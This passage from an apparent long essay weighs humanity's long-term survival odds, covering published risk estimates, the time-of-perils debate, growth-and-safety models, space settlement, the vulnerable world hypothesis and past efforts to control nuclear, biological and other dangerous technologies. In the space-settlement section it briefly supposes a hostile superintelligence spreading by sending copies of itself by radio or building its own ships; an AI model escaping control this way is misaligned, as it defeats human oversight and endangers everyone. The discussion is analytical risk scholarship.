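If natural risks were the only ones, humanity would therefore have at least an 89% chance of surviving 10,000 years under the looser of the two probable bounds, and about 99% under the tighter one. The first figure is just short of the 90% goal and the second exceeds it. But the bounds are based on the survival of our species, which spent most of its history in small bands of foragers. Ice ages that foragers survived might still have brought down a civilisation of billions that depends on farming, so the chance that nature interrupts a good human future must be higher than these figures imply, by an unknown amount. The bounds also can't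 be relied on for dangers that people create, because the track record for those is so short.

### What people have estimated

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known judgements about these newer dangers in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the following century at 1 in 6. Unaligned AI was the largest risk, at 1 in 10. He gave engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers 1 in 30 each, and other human-made dangers 1 in 50. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each got 1 in 1,000, and natural risks were smaller. He warned that any of these estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

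If one removes the AI entry and treats the rest as independent, the chance of avoiding every remaining catastrophe for a century is

(1 − 1/30)² × (1 − 1/50) × (1 − 1/1,000)³ × (1 − 1/5,000) ≈ 0.913

where the last factor covers natural disasters and natural pandemics. About 9% a century remains. Civilisation's chance of surviving 1,000 years at that rate is about 40%, compared with 16% if AI is included. On Ord's numbers, then, giving up AI would more than double humanity's chances over a millennium but would not bring what he calls existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. To reach the 10,000-year goal, people would have to cut the remaining risk roughly ninetyfold.

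More than half of that 9% comes from Ord's two catch-all entries, for other and unforeseen human-made dangers. No government can design a programme against a danger that nobody has identified. Ord's estimates might also be different for a world without superintelligence. That world would not have any help a superintelligence might have given against pandemics, while tool AI could still make pathogens easier to design.

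Ord's figures are one person's judgements, so it helps to compare them with those of a larger group. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had about 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were specialists in the relevant dangers. Participants forecast alone, then debated within their own group, then with the other group, and could revise their answers at each stage. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would soon be resolved, and for predicting other participants' answers on some questions that would not.

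In the tournament's published results, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The two groups remained far apart even after hearing each other's arguments. The gap was wider still for extinction through biological catastrophe, where Clancy calculates that the specialists' estimate of annual risk was about 140 times the superforecasters'. He leans towards the superforecasters, who have the better record in general, though a record of predicting elections and prices a year ahead is weak evidence of skill at predicting unprecedented events over 80 years.

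Earlier estimates had mostly been high. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 30% chance of not surviving the next five centuries. Bostrom also notes that publication bias may have skewed the published estimates upward, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

The table converts these judgements into a constant risk and projects it forward, although none of the forecasters claimed that the risk would be constant. Ord's row covers all existential catastrophes, while the other rows cover only extinction.

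| Judgement | Risk per century | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all causes | 17% | 16% | almost 0% |
| Ord, without AI | 9% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Tournament specialists, all causes | 8% | 45% | 0.04% |
| Leslie, all causes | 7% | 49% | 0.08% |
| Tournament superforecasters, all causes | 1.3% | 88% | 28% |

Subtracting one median from another is not strictly valid, but taking the AI forecasts out of the totals gives a rough idea of the risk the tournament implies for a world without superintelligence. The specialists' figures imply about a two-thirds chance of surviving 1,000 years. The superforecasters' figures imply about a 93% chance of surviving 1,000 years and a little under 50% of surviving 10,000. Even that lower risk is several times too high for a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 years, though it is compatible with a good thousand years.

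The projections can also understate the chance of survival when the true rate is uncertain. If the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% a century, the average is about 5%, and a constant 5% would give civilisation roughly a 0.6% chance of lasting 10,000 years. But the actual chance is about 45%, nearly all of it from the case where the lower rate is correct. Anyone who thinks there is a fair chance that the world is, or could become, very safe should therefore think there is nearly as good a chance that civilisation lasts.

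### The time of perils

Many people who give high estimates of the risk this century think humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which it has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to manage that power. They expect the risk to drop to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined many planets going through the same thing.

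The philosopher David Thorstad examines this hypothesis in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He first assumes that every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r*, which makes the expected value of the future *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a 20% risk per century, humanity can expect the equivalent of only four more centuries, while at 0.1% it can expect nearly a thousand. Even cutting the risk from 20% to 2% in every future century would add only 45 centuries' worth of value.

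Thorstad's target is the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value. He argues that people who believe the risk is high can't defend that claim unless they also believe it will soon fall sharply. The same applies to hopes for a lasting human future. If dangerous conditions last *N* centuries at risk *r* and then give way to a lower risk *r*ₗ, the value of the future becomes

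*V* = *v*(1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ)(1 − *r*)/*r* + *v*(1 − *r*)ᴺ(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ

If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, humanity can expect to last about 640 centuries. If the high-risk period lasts ten centuries instead, that falls to about 110. If it lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% per century, the figure is about 65. So for humanity to last long, the high-risk period has to end soon and the risk afterwards has to be very low.

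For a civilisation to last, its risk of catastrophe must keep falling, because a modest one-off reduction is not enough. If the risk starts at Ord's 9% per century without AI, halving it once would give civilisation a 63% chance of surviving 1,000 years but only a 1% chance of surviving 10,000. If the risk instead halved every century indefinitely, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 83%, or about 48% if it halved every five centuries. These rates of decline are only illustrations.

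Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported, and its defenders have often asserted it without much argument. The tournament offers some weak evidence for it. Clancy reports forecasts for a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. The specialists' medians were 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. Those figures imply a yearly risk of about 0.15% until 2030, 0.36% for the next twenty years and only 0.05% after that, which closely fits a time of perils. The superforecasters' medians, 0.25%, 1.5% and 4%, imply hardly any decline after 2050. Even the specialists' decline may be partly an artefact, because a median at each date does not show what any one person expected.

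Without superintelligent planning, the risk might still fall if people grew wiser, grew richer and spent more on safety, or spread beyond Earth.

Sagan put his hope in wisdom, writing that the civilisations that survive "place limits on what may and what must not be done". People can learn from close calls, and wisdom, unlike wealth, doesn't run into physical limits. But Thorstad's requirement of a large, early fall in risk is hard to meet through wisdom. Nobody has measured how fast wisdom grows, and it would have to grow faster than destructive power, which in some fields grows faster than a generation can learn. Wisdom would also have to reach nearly everyone with access to the worst weapons, because a society that becomes wiser on average can still be vulnerable to its least wise members.

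### Whether wealth would buy safety

Thorstad regards rising safety spending as the best argument for the time of perils, according to *Summary*, an account of his paper. On this argument, existential risk follows a Kuznets curve, rising and then falling as societies grow richer, as economists have proposed for pollution. Poor societies accept danger in exchange for growth, but as they become richer they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety.

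Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn this into a model. Technology *A* grows at a steady rate *g* and sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses what fraction *x* of this they actually consume, so consumption is *C* = *Ax*. The rest goes on safety, which includes output forgone because of bans. The hazard rate is

*h* = *kA*^α *x*^β

where *k* is a constant. Since α is positive, more advanced technology is more dangerous under an unchanged policy. The model also assumes that β is greater than both 1 and α. To see why β has to exceed α, replace *x* with *C*/*A*, which gives *h* = *kA*^(α−β)*C*^β. If consumption stays fixed while technology advances, the hazard falls only when β is greater than α. Otherwise no amount of progress can make people safer without making them poorer.

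Given those assumptions, civilisation has a positive chance of surviving forever if and only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is greater than 1. The benefit of one more unit of consumption is proportional to *C*^(−γ). When γ is above 1, the benefit of consuming 1% more keeps shrinking as people get richer, while the value of the future they would endanger levels off at a constant. The planner therefore keeps lowering the hazard, which falls exponentially. When γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or not at all. Macroeconomic evidence tends to favour values above 1.

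The planner does not need to care much about distant generations for civilisation to have a good chance of lasting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation discounts the future at 2% a year, with 2% growth and γ at 1.5. It sets today's hazard at 0.1% a year, the figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in his review of climate change. In the simulation, the hazard rises for about 25 more years and then declines, and civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving forever.

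The decline is slow, however. With these parameters the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve, and over 90% of the cumulative risk comes after the peak. At that pace the hazard would take well over a thousand years to reach 1 in 95,000 a year, and potential output would by then have grown roughly a hundred billionfold. People would also have to devote an ever larger share of that output to safety, exceeding 90% about two centuries after they began cutting back, although their consumption would still rise. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make the graph clear, so none of these numbers is a forecast. The hazard could fall much faster if safety turned out to be cheaper.

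Endless growth is nevertheless a problem for a human future with limited material resources. In this model, if technology stops advancing, the hazard stops falling and survival forever becomes impossible. Slower growth can be enough, but with the simulation's parameters technology would still have to increase faster than the fifth power of time. People who wanted civilisation to last only 10,000 years could stop advancing technology once the hazard was low enough, but they would need much better safety measures than the simulation assumes to reach that point before growth ran out.

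Thorstad objects that consumption drives risk in the model, whereas in reality the most worrying dangers seem to come from technology. He was criticising a 2020 draft by Aschenbrenner, and the later version makes the hazard rise with technology directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers him. It does answer his point about what causes the risk, but it doesn't show that β exceeds α, meaning that spending can reduce risk faster than progress increases it. That is still an assumption about technologies nobody has seen yet.

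A second difficulty is that no single planner governs the world. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of conquest can drive states, however rich, to spend on dangerous weapons. Clancy lists signs that rich countries shift towards safety, such as the growing share of research devoted to health and the rising cost of complying with health, safety and environmental regulation. But most of that spending protects the people who pay for it. Preventing extinction also benefits rivals and future generations, so each country has a reason to leave it to others. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is far too low because it omits regulation and measures with wider aims. They accept that bad policy could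 weaken or reverse their result.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that faster progress usually makes people safer in the long run, because it shortens the time spent at dangerous levels of technology and makes people willing to pay for safety sooner. In their simulation, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In the abstract of their 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate which minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high. This counts against halting technology in general, but not against refusing a single technology, and they say that severe regulation is one of the main ways wealth reduces risk. A ban on superintelligence could be a sacrifice that the planner in their model would make, provided that other progress continued.

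### Settlements off Earth as insurance

Vinge wanted self-sufficient settlements in space, and a simple calculation shows their appeal. Suppose each world has an independent 9% chance of being destroyed each century, and survivors resettle any lost world before the next century begins. Humanity then dies out only if every world is destroyed in the same century.

| Self-sufficient worlds | Risk of losing all per century | Survives 10,000 years | The same, with a 1% shared risk per century |
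|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 44% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 93% | 34% |
| 4 | 0.007% | 99% | 36% |

Three worlds would be enough to meet the 90% goal if their dangers were independent. But extra worlds soon stop helping if some disasters can destroy them all at once. With a shared risk of 1% per century, the chance of surviving 10,000 years can't exceed 37%, however many worlds are settled.

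The value of settlements therefore depends on which dangers can cross space. Settlements would guard well against asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and ruinous climate change, which affect one planet at a time, and would also help against a nuclear war confined to Earth. They would probably protect well against pandemics, because a journey of several months acts as a quarantine, although a disease that spends a long time without symptoms could get through. The purely natural dangers on this list threaten humanity least, so much of the benefit would have to come from protection against wars and pandemics.

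Settlements would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence, which could send copies of itself by radio or build its own ships. A totalitarian ideology could spread in the same way. Distance also would not stop a deliberate attack by a government able to reach every settlement. A colony that imported its medicines or computer chips from Earth would not outlive it for long. Selection among settlements might also favour the least cautious.

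Thorstad doubts that settling space would lower the risk of extinction enough to rescue the case for a very long future. *Space settlement and the time of perils* disputes this, arguing that our species, like others, is more likely to survive if it is widely distributed. The table partly supports both views. Spreading out protects very well against local disasters, but the risks that all settlements share still limit how long a civilisation is likely to last, and only better institutions or defences can raise that limit.

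Expanding into space may bring its own dangers. According to The Space Review, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* that it is an existential threat comparable to nuclear war. Bowen, a specialist in space warfare, does not accept all of Deudney's arguments but finds the control of asteroids particularly worrying. The technology that could steer an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it, deliberately or by accident. Vinge conceded that cheap access to orbit comes close to a capability for mass destruction, but he hoped this short-term risk would be small and thought the long-term gain in safety was worth it.

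Self-sufficient settlements may also not be possible at all. *Space as a Window* argues that the burden of proof lies with those who say people can live in space, since nobody has demonstrated it. That seems right for plans that count on settlements soon. In 2007 Vinge thought that launch costs had to fall at least tenfold before a serious programme could begin. Even with cheap launches, a settlement would have to make everything it needs and raise healthy children for generations. Over a thousand years the obstacles look easier to overcome, but people would have to survive much of that time on one planet, including through the risks of this century and the next.

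## Why dangerous technologies are hard to steer through

Most of the risk that Ord estimated for the coming century comes from things people make, so a civilisation's chances depend heavily on which technologies it develops and in what order. Nobody decides that order, which results from the separate choices of thousands of laboratories, companies and armies. Together, those choices could prevent a good future even if one is possible and most people want it.

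### Three barriers to steering

*On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that today's world of nuclear weapons and climate change doesn't look much like what people in the 1870s presumably hoped for their great-great-grandchildren. It argues that people have little control over the long run because they don't understand well how their actions affect it, many of them care more about the near future, and they struggle to work together towards common goals.

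As a result, forces that nobody chose determine much of what happens, as in Assadi's evolutionary future. Market competition and individual people's taste for meat created factory farming, which many people find repugnant. Even laws and institutions that people chose may keep operating in conditions their founders never foresaw.

The essay describes a way out called the "Choice Transition", after which someone deliberately controls which new forces gain influence over the world. A powerful enough agent or coalition could bring this about if it had enough foresight, cared enough about distant consequences and coordinated well enough to act. This doesn't require a single ruler, and the essay suggests that a liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate might qualify. But the world falls far short in all three, and according to the essay, AI will probably supply much of the missing foresight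 and coordination. People who refuse superintelligence would have to rely on tool AI and better institutions instead.

The essay treats all three barriers as matters of degree, and people have sometimes overcome them well enough to change history, as in the campaigns against slavery. People could also secure a lasting future while leaving most of history unplanned, if they reliably avoided the few developments that would ruin it. How hard that is depends on how dangerous those developments are and how many people could bring them about.

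### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

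The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The present world is in this condition because it has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
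- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if humanity would survive every such disaster.

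One of the four types of vulnerability Bostrom distinguishes is that mass destruction becomes too easy. His example is "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, the method would eventually have leaked, and someone in almost every large city might have used it. A technology that is harder to use can be just as dangerous if it is more destructive. Civilisation might survive if five semi-skilled people could build one crude bomb in a year, but it probably would not if the same effort could produce a pathogen able to kill billions, because a single success would be enough to destroy it.

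Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people today. Suppose that number stays constant and a single successful attack would end civilisation. For civilisation to have a 90% chance of avoiding such an attack for 10,000 years, each of these people could have at most about a 1 in 760 million chance of succeeding in any given year.

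A "safe first strike" vulnerability could lead even ordinary leaders to launch a devastating attack. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because their missile submarines were hard to find. If technology had made submarines easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped largely unharmed. Leaders might then have attacked out of fear that the other side would.

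In his "worse global warming" scenario, Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions heat the world by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single actor can do much harm, but a great many people have reasons to do a little. He suspects that saving less than 1% of annual income might tempt half the world's population to do something that would devastate civilisation if that many people did it.

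The last type, "surprising strangelets", is an accident that better coordination would not prevent, because everyone believes the technology is safe. For example, a physics experiment might unexpectedly convert the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but calculations can be wrong. Scientists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but in 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

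A measure that works against one type may do little against another. Friendlier relations between a few governments would make a first strike much less likely, but they wouldn't stop a lone attacker. Shrinking the apocalyptic residual would also help less than one might expect, because nobody knows how many attackers a given weapon would require. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale covering five factors of ten, halving the residual lowers the chance of devastation by only log₁₀2/5, or about 6 percentage points. Bostrom suggests a reduction of 5% or 10%. His general remedies are much more effective policing, including surveillance, and stronger global governance.

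### How well the objections work

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, not that it is true. Humanity hasn't yet invented a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, but this is weak evidence against the hypothesis because the most powerful technologies are also the newest.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay defending free and rapid progress, replies that dangerous inventions have antidotes. Vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could each defeat an engineered disease. The essay concludes that people should invent more things in parallel, and faster, so that antidotes arrive before the dangers or soon after. It supports this by noting that harmless inventions vastly outnumber those that could destroy civilization, but this doesn't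 show that any of them would stop a particular weapon.

Commenters on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also object that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered. Defenders may have to maintain protection everywhere against a weapon that an attacker may need to use only once. The author replies that an antidote counts only if it is cheap enough. If a virus costs $5 per infection, for example, the vaccine might need to cost $1 a dose. This stricter definition keeps the argument consistent, but it makes the claim that every weapon has an antidote much harder to believe.

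Slow deployment can weaken the case for faster research. Suppose a weapon would arrive in 10 years and its antidote in 40. Doubling the pace of research would halve the dangerous gap, from 30 years to 15. But if delivering the antidote to everyone takes another 20 years at either pace, the gap shrinks only from 50 years to 35, and the weapon still arrives five years sooner.

The essay is more persuasive about regulation. Lasers could make uranium enrichment cheaper for both power stations and bombs. Banning this method would restrain companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want to sell electricity, but might have little effect on North Korea or Iran. Careless rules can therefore hold back the safest users most. This is a much better argument against controlling whole fields of research than against banning something with few peaceful uses.

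In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects to Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn. Each technology depends on others, he argues, so researchers could map the possibilities, identify the dangerous ones and avoid developing them. Bostrom accepts that inventors often get clues in advance. But a map of dangers can also guide people to them. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Nielsen recounts how Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, said in an interview published in a book that one bomb design was so simple he wouldn't describe it. The book prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. The difficulty of obtaining fissile material was a much better safeguard than Taylor's refusal to give details.

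In a later essay, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that it is a mistake to ask whether the hypothesis is true or false, because vulnerability comes in degrees and changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but not extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's survival, but only by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks biotechnology now makes world-changing destruction plausible for smaller groups with far fewer resources. Treating vulnerability as a matter of degree is more useful for thinking about a human future, because people can then ask which dangers are growing and what would reduce them.

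Nielsen also believes that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, because there are far too many to explore. That doesn't refute Bostrom's completion conjecture, which concerns capabilities rather than particular inventions. People may never discover a particular virus but still learn to make others that are just as deadly.

Civilisation could collapse even without a black ball. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim considers whether a certain type of complexity makes civilisation fragile, so that many interacting failures could cause a catastrophe. If it does, Perrow's warning about safety mechanisms also applies to defences against dangerous technologies.

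The objections show that some vulnerabilities can close and that people have some influence over which ones open, but not that antidotes will arrive in time unless someone tries to develop them sooner.

### Getting protection first

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This can help even if every possible technology eventually arrives, because a vaccine platform is much more useful if it exists before an engineered disease appears. Bostrom would avoid work on bioweapons and laser enrichment, hesitate to speed up the development of DNA synthesis machines, and promote systems that detect outbreaks or secret weapons programmes.

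The order of development is hard to choose because the same knowledge often has both beneficial and dangerous uses. Nielsen gives the example of Evo 2, an AI model of DNA trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, so it performs very badly at designing human viruses. But the model is openly available, and Nielsen thinks further training would almost certainly remove the safeguard. Gene therapists would have good reason to do this because they need viruses that enter human cells and evade the immune system.

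Even defensive technologies can be dangerous, because protecting against one vulnerability could create another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for finding software flaws help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a truly effective missile defence would let a nuclear power strike first without fear of retaliation.

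*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes spreading technologies that favour defenders and restricting potentially catastrophic ones that favour attackers. It puts biology in the second group because a pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a cure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that relying on defences may be hopeless if some weapons are much easier to build than to stop. Bostrom likewise thinks differential development mainly buys time when attackers have a lasting advantage.

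Even where a good defence is possible, someone has to pay for it. Nielsen observes that markets supply safety well when customers quickly notice its absence. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow or falls on other people, as with asbestos and air pollution. Societies can fill this gap. The United States, for instance, was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014. But fires happen every day, and voters may be less willing to pay for protection against a disaster that has never happened.

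Research is also spread across many countries, companies and universities, so Vinge's argument from competition applies to laboratories as well as states. Past attempts to control technology show when rivals have still managed to hold back.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines, and inspect all other nuclear activities. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and refused to give up the veto or accept such intrusive inspections. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Both governments knew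 how destructive the weapon was, but they failed to agree because neither would accept being vulnerable to the other during the changeover.

Later agreements were more limited. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections to tell them apart from earthquakes. Most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors track their nuclear material. But inspectors missed a secret Iraqi programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

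The superpowers also limited their own missiles and bombers, which each side could count by satellite and later through on-site inspections. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but the last treaty restricting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and efforts against proliferation. Those efforts were much easier because fissile material is scarce. Arms control has reduced the danger of nuclear war but hasn't removed it. Nielsen counts at least two occasions when one person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange.

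The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further on paper by banning the development, production and stockpiling of an entire class of weapon. But it provided no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued over that explanation for years. Much of the truth emerged only after one senior scientist defected in 1989 and another left in 1992, the year Russia's president admitted that the programme had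 existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he had long believed the Americans were cheating too.

Negotiators later spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would endanger commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching violators. Violations were indeed hard to detect, because vaccine factories and weapons laboratories can use much of the same equipment. The renunciation that Joy cited as a precedent was one-sided, because the treaty did not stop America's main rival from developing biological weapons.

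### Ozone and recombinant DNA

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a much better precedent. It controls the production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland had identified the danger in 1974, and British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. The protocol requires governments to report how much of each chemical their countries make, import and export. It also restricts trade with countries outside it, and a fund helps poorer countries switch to substitutes.

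Independent scientists can also check these reports by measuring the air. In 2018 they announced that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. Companies had still cheated after decades of near-universal agreement, but outsiders caught them without entering a factory. Some of the replacement chemicals, however, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

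Scientists have also restrained themselves. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses might escape. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

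As far as anyone knows, the moratorium held, although nobody policed it. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their scientists knew one another. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines, which it could enforce by withholding grants, but private companies followed them voluntarily. Regulators relaxed the rules as time passed without the feared accidents. The pause was far easier to accept than a permanent ban because it lasted only months and scientists could expect to resume their experiments. The meeting also focused on preventing accidents and set aside deliberate misuse. At the time, Biopreparat was starting to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

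### Mirror life

Biologists face a decision that may need to last much longer. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but chemists have already built some mirror proteins and used them to copy mirror genetic material.

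In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune defences depend on recognising and breaking down molecules of the usual handedness, so they might largely fail against a mirror infection. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might fail too, which could allow mirror bacteria to spread through ecosystems and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists thought such an organism was probably at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to create one, or fund attempts to, unless compelling evidence shows that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala, gave up her work towards a mirror cell.

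Scientists continued the discussion at meetings in Asilomar, Paris and Manchester during 2025, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. These recommendations do not bind governments or laboratories. Researchers also disagree about how early to stop work that could lead to a mirror organism. Mirror proteins could become long-lasting medicines, and they would be much easier to produce with a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins inside a cell. But building a mirror ribosome would also be a major step towards a mirror organism.

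Scientists recognised the danger of mirror life long before anyone could create it. Forgoing it would sacrifice few benefits, because chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without making anything that lives. The weak point is compliance, because although funders can refuse grants and suppliers of mirror DNA components could screen their customers, a determined military programme could make its own supplies in secret. Restraint has required little sacrifice so far, so it is unclear how well it would hold if the last steps towards creating mirror life became easy.

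### Nanotechnology, a danger debated in advance

People argued about molecular nanotechnology even earlier in its development. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything by placing molecules precisely. He warned that machines able to copy themselves might escape and consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". He doubted that people could suppress the technology and hoped that responsible countries would develop it first and build defences.

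Bostrom thought advanced molecular manufacturing might produce weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs or engineered diseases, but also better protection against disease. It could be especially hard to control because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes, it could in principle run on cheap raw materials, which would leave inspectors with nothing like plutonium to track.

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued publicly with Drexler between 2001 and 2003. Smalley said that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to handle individual atoms and too sticky to release them. Drexler replied that his designs didn't need fingers because they would guide larger reactive molecules into place. He added that enzymes and ribosomes already build things with molecular precision. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably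 predict what such systems would eventually be able to do. Meanwhile, most research money for "nanotechnology" went to materials and chemistry.

The debate did produce a useful argument from Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who argued in 2004 that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, so developers could avoid that danger by design. But nobody yet knows how to build an assembler, so the fact that none exists is little evidence about whether people can restrain themselves. The case also shows a limit of Ćirković's proposed map, because forty years after Drexler's book, researchers can describe the possible danger in detail but still don't know how far away it is or whether it exists.

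### What separates success from failure

The table rates the cases in which people attempted control. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Substitute | Visible violations | Few producers | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | None | Only with intrusive inspections | At first | Very high | Never adopted |
| Later nuclear treaties | Allies' protection, for some | Often | Yes | Very high | Slower spread and smaller arsenals |
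| Biological weapons ban | Nuclear deterrence, for some | Rarely | No | Disputed | Large secret violation |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, at moderate cost | Yes | Yes | Small | Near-complete phase-out |
| Asilomar | Safer experiments | Partly, through publications | Yes | Seemed small | Pause held, then became rules |
| Mirror life | Often, chemical synthesis | Partly | Yes, so far | Seems small | Voluntary restraint so far |

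Control worked best where countries lost little by giving a technology up. But the nuclear treaties suggest that even weapons of high military value can be controlled to some extent. Rivals accepted limits on arms they considered vital when they could count each other's weapons and still keep enough to deter an attack. They would not accept abolition, because a country that hid a few bombs would then have had an enormous advantage. Many governments were willing to give up biological weapons under the ban, but none could tell whether the others had done so.

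Six cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, especially since the Montreal Protocol had all of them in its favour. Its supporters could also point to the hole in the ozone layer to persuade doubters, whereas the first clear evidence of a black ball might be the catastrophe itself.

People can sometimes create these favourable conditions. The United States launched satellites to detect nuclear explosions the same year it signed the test ban, and chemical companies developed alternatives to CFCs once they expected regulation. Better detectors and cheaper substitutes may therefore be among the most valuable protective technologies, because they make it easier for rivals to agree. They would help least against a weapon that one person could make at home from common materials. If such a weapon is possible, people would need to prevent anyone from discovering how to make it, or have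 a defence in place before someone did.

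## Keeping superintelligence unbuilt

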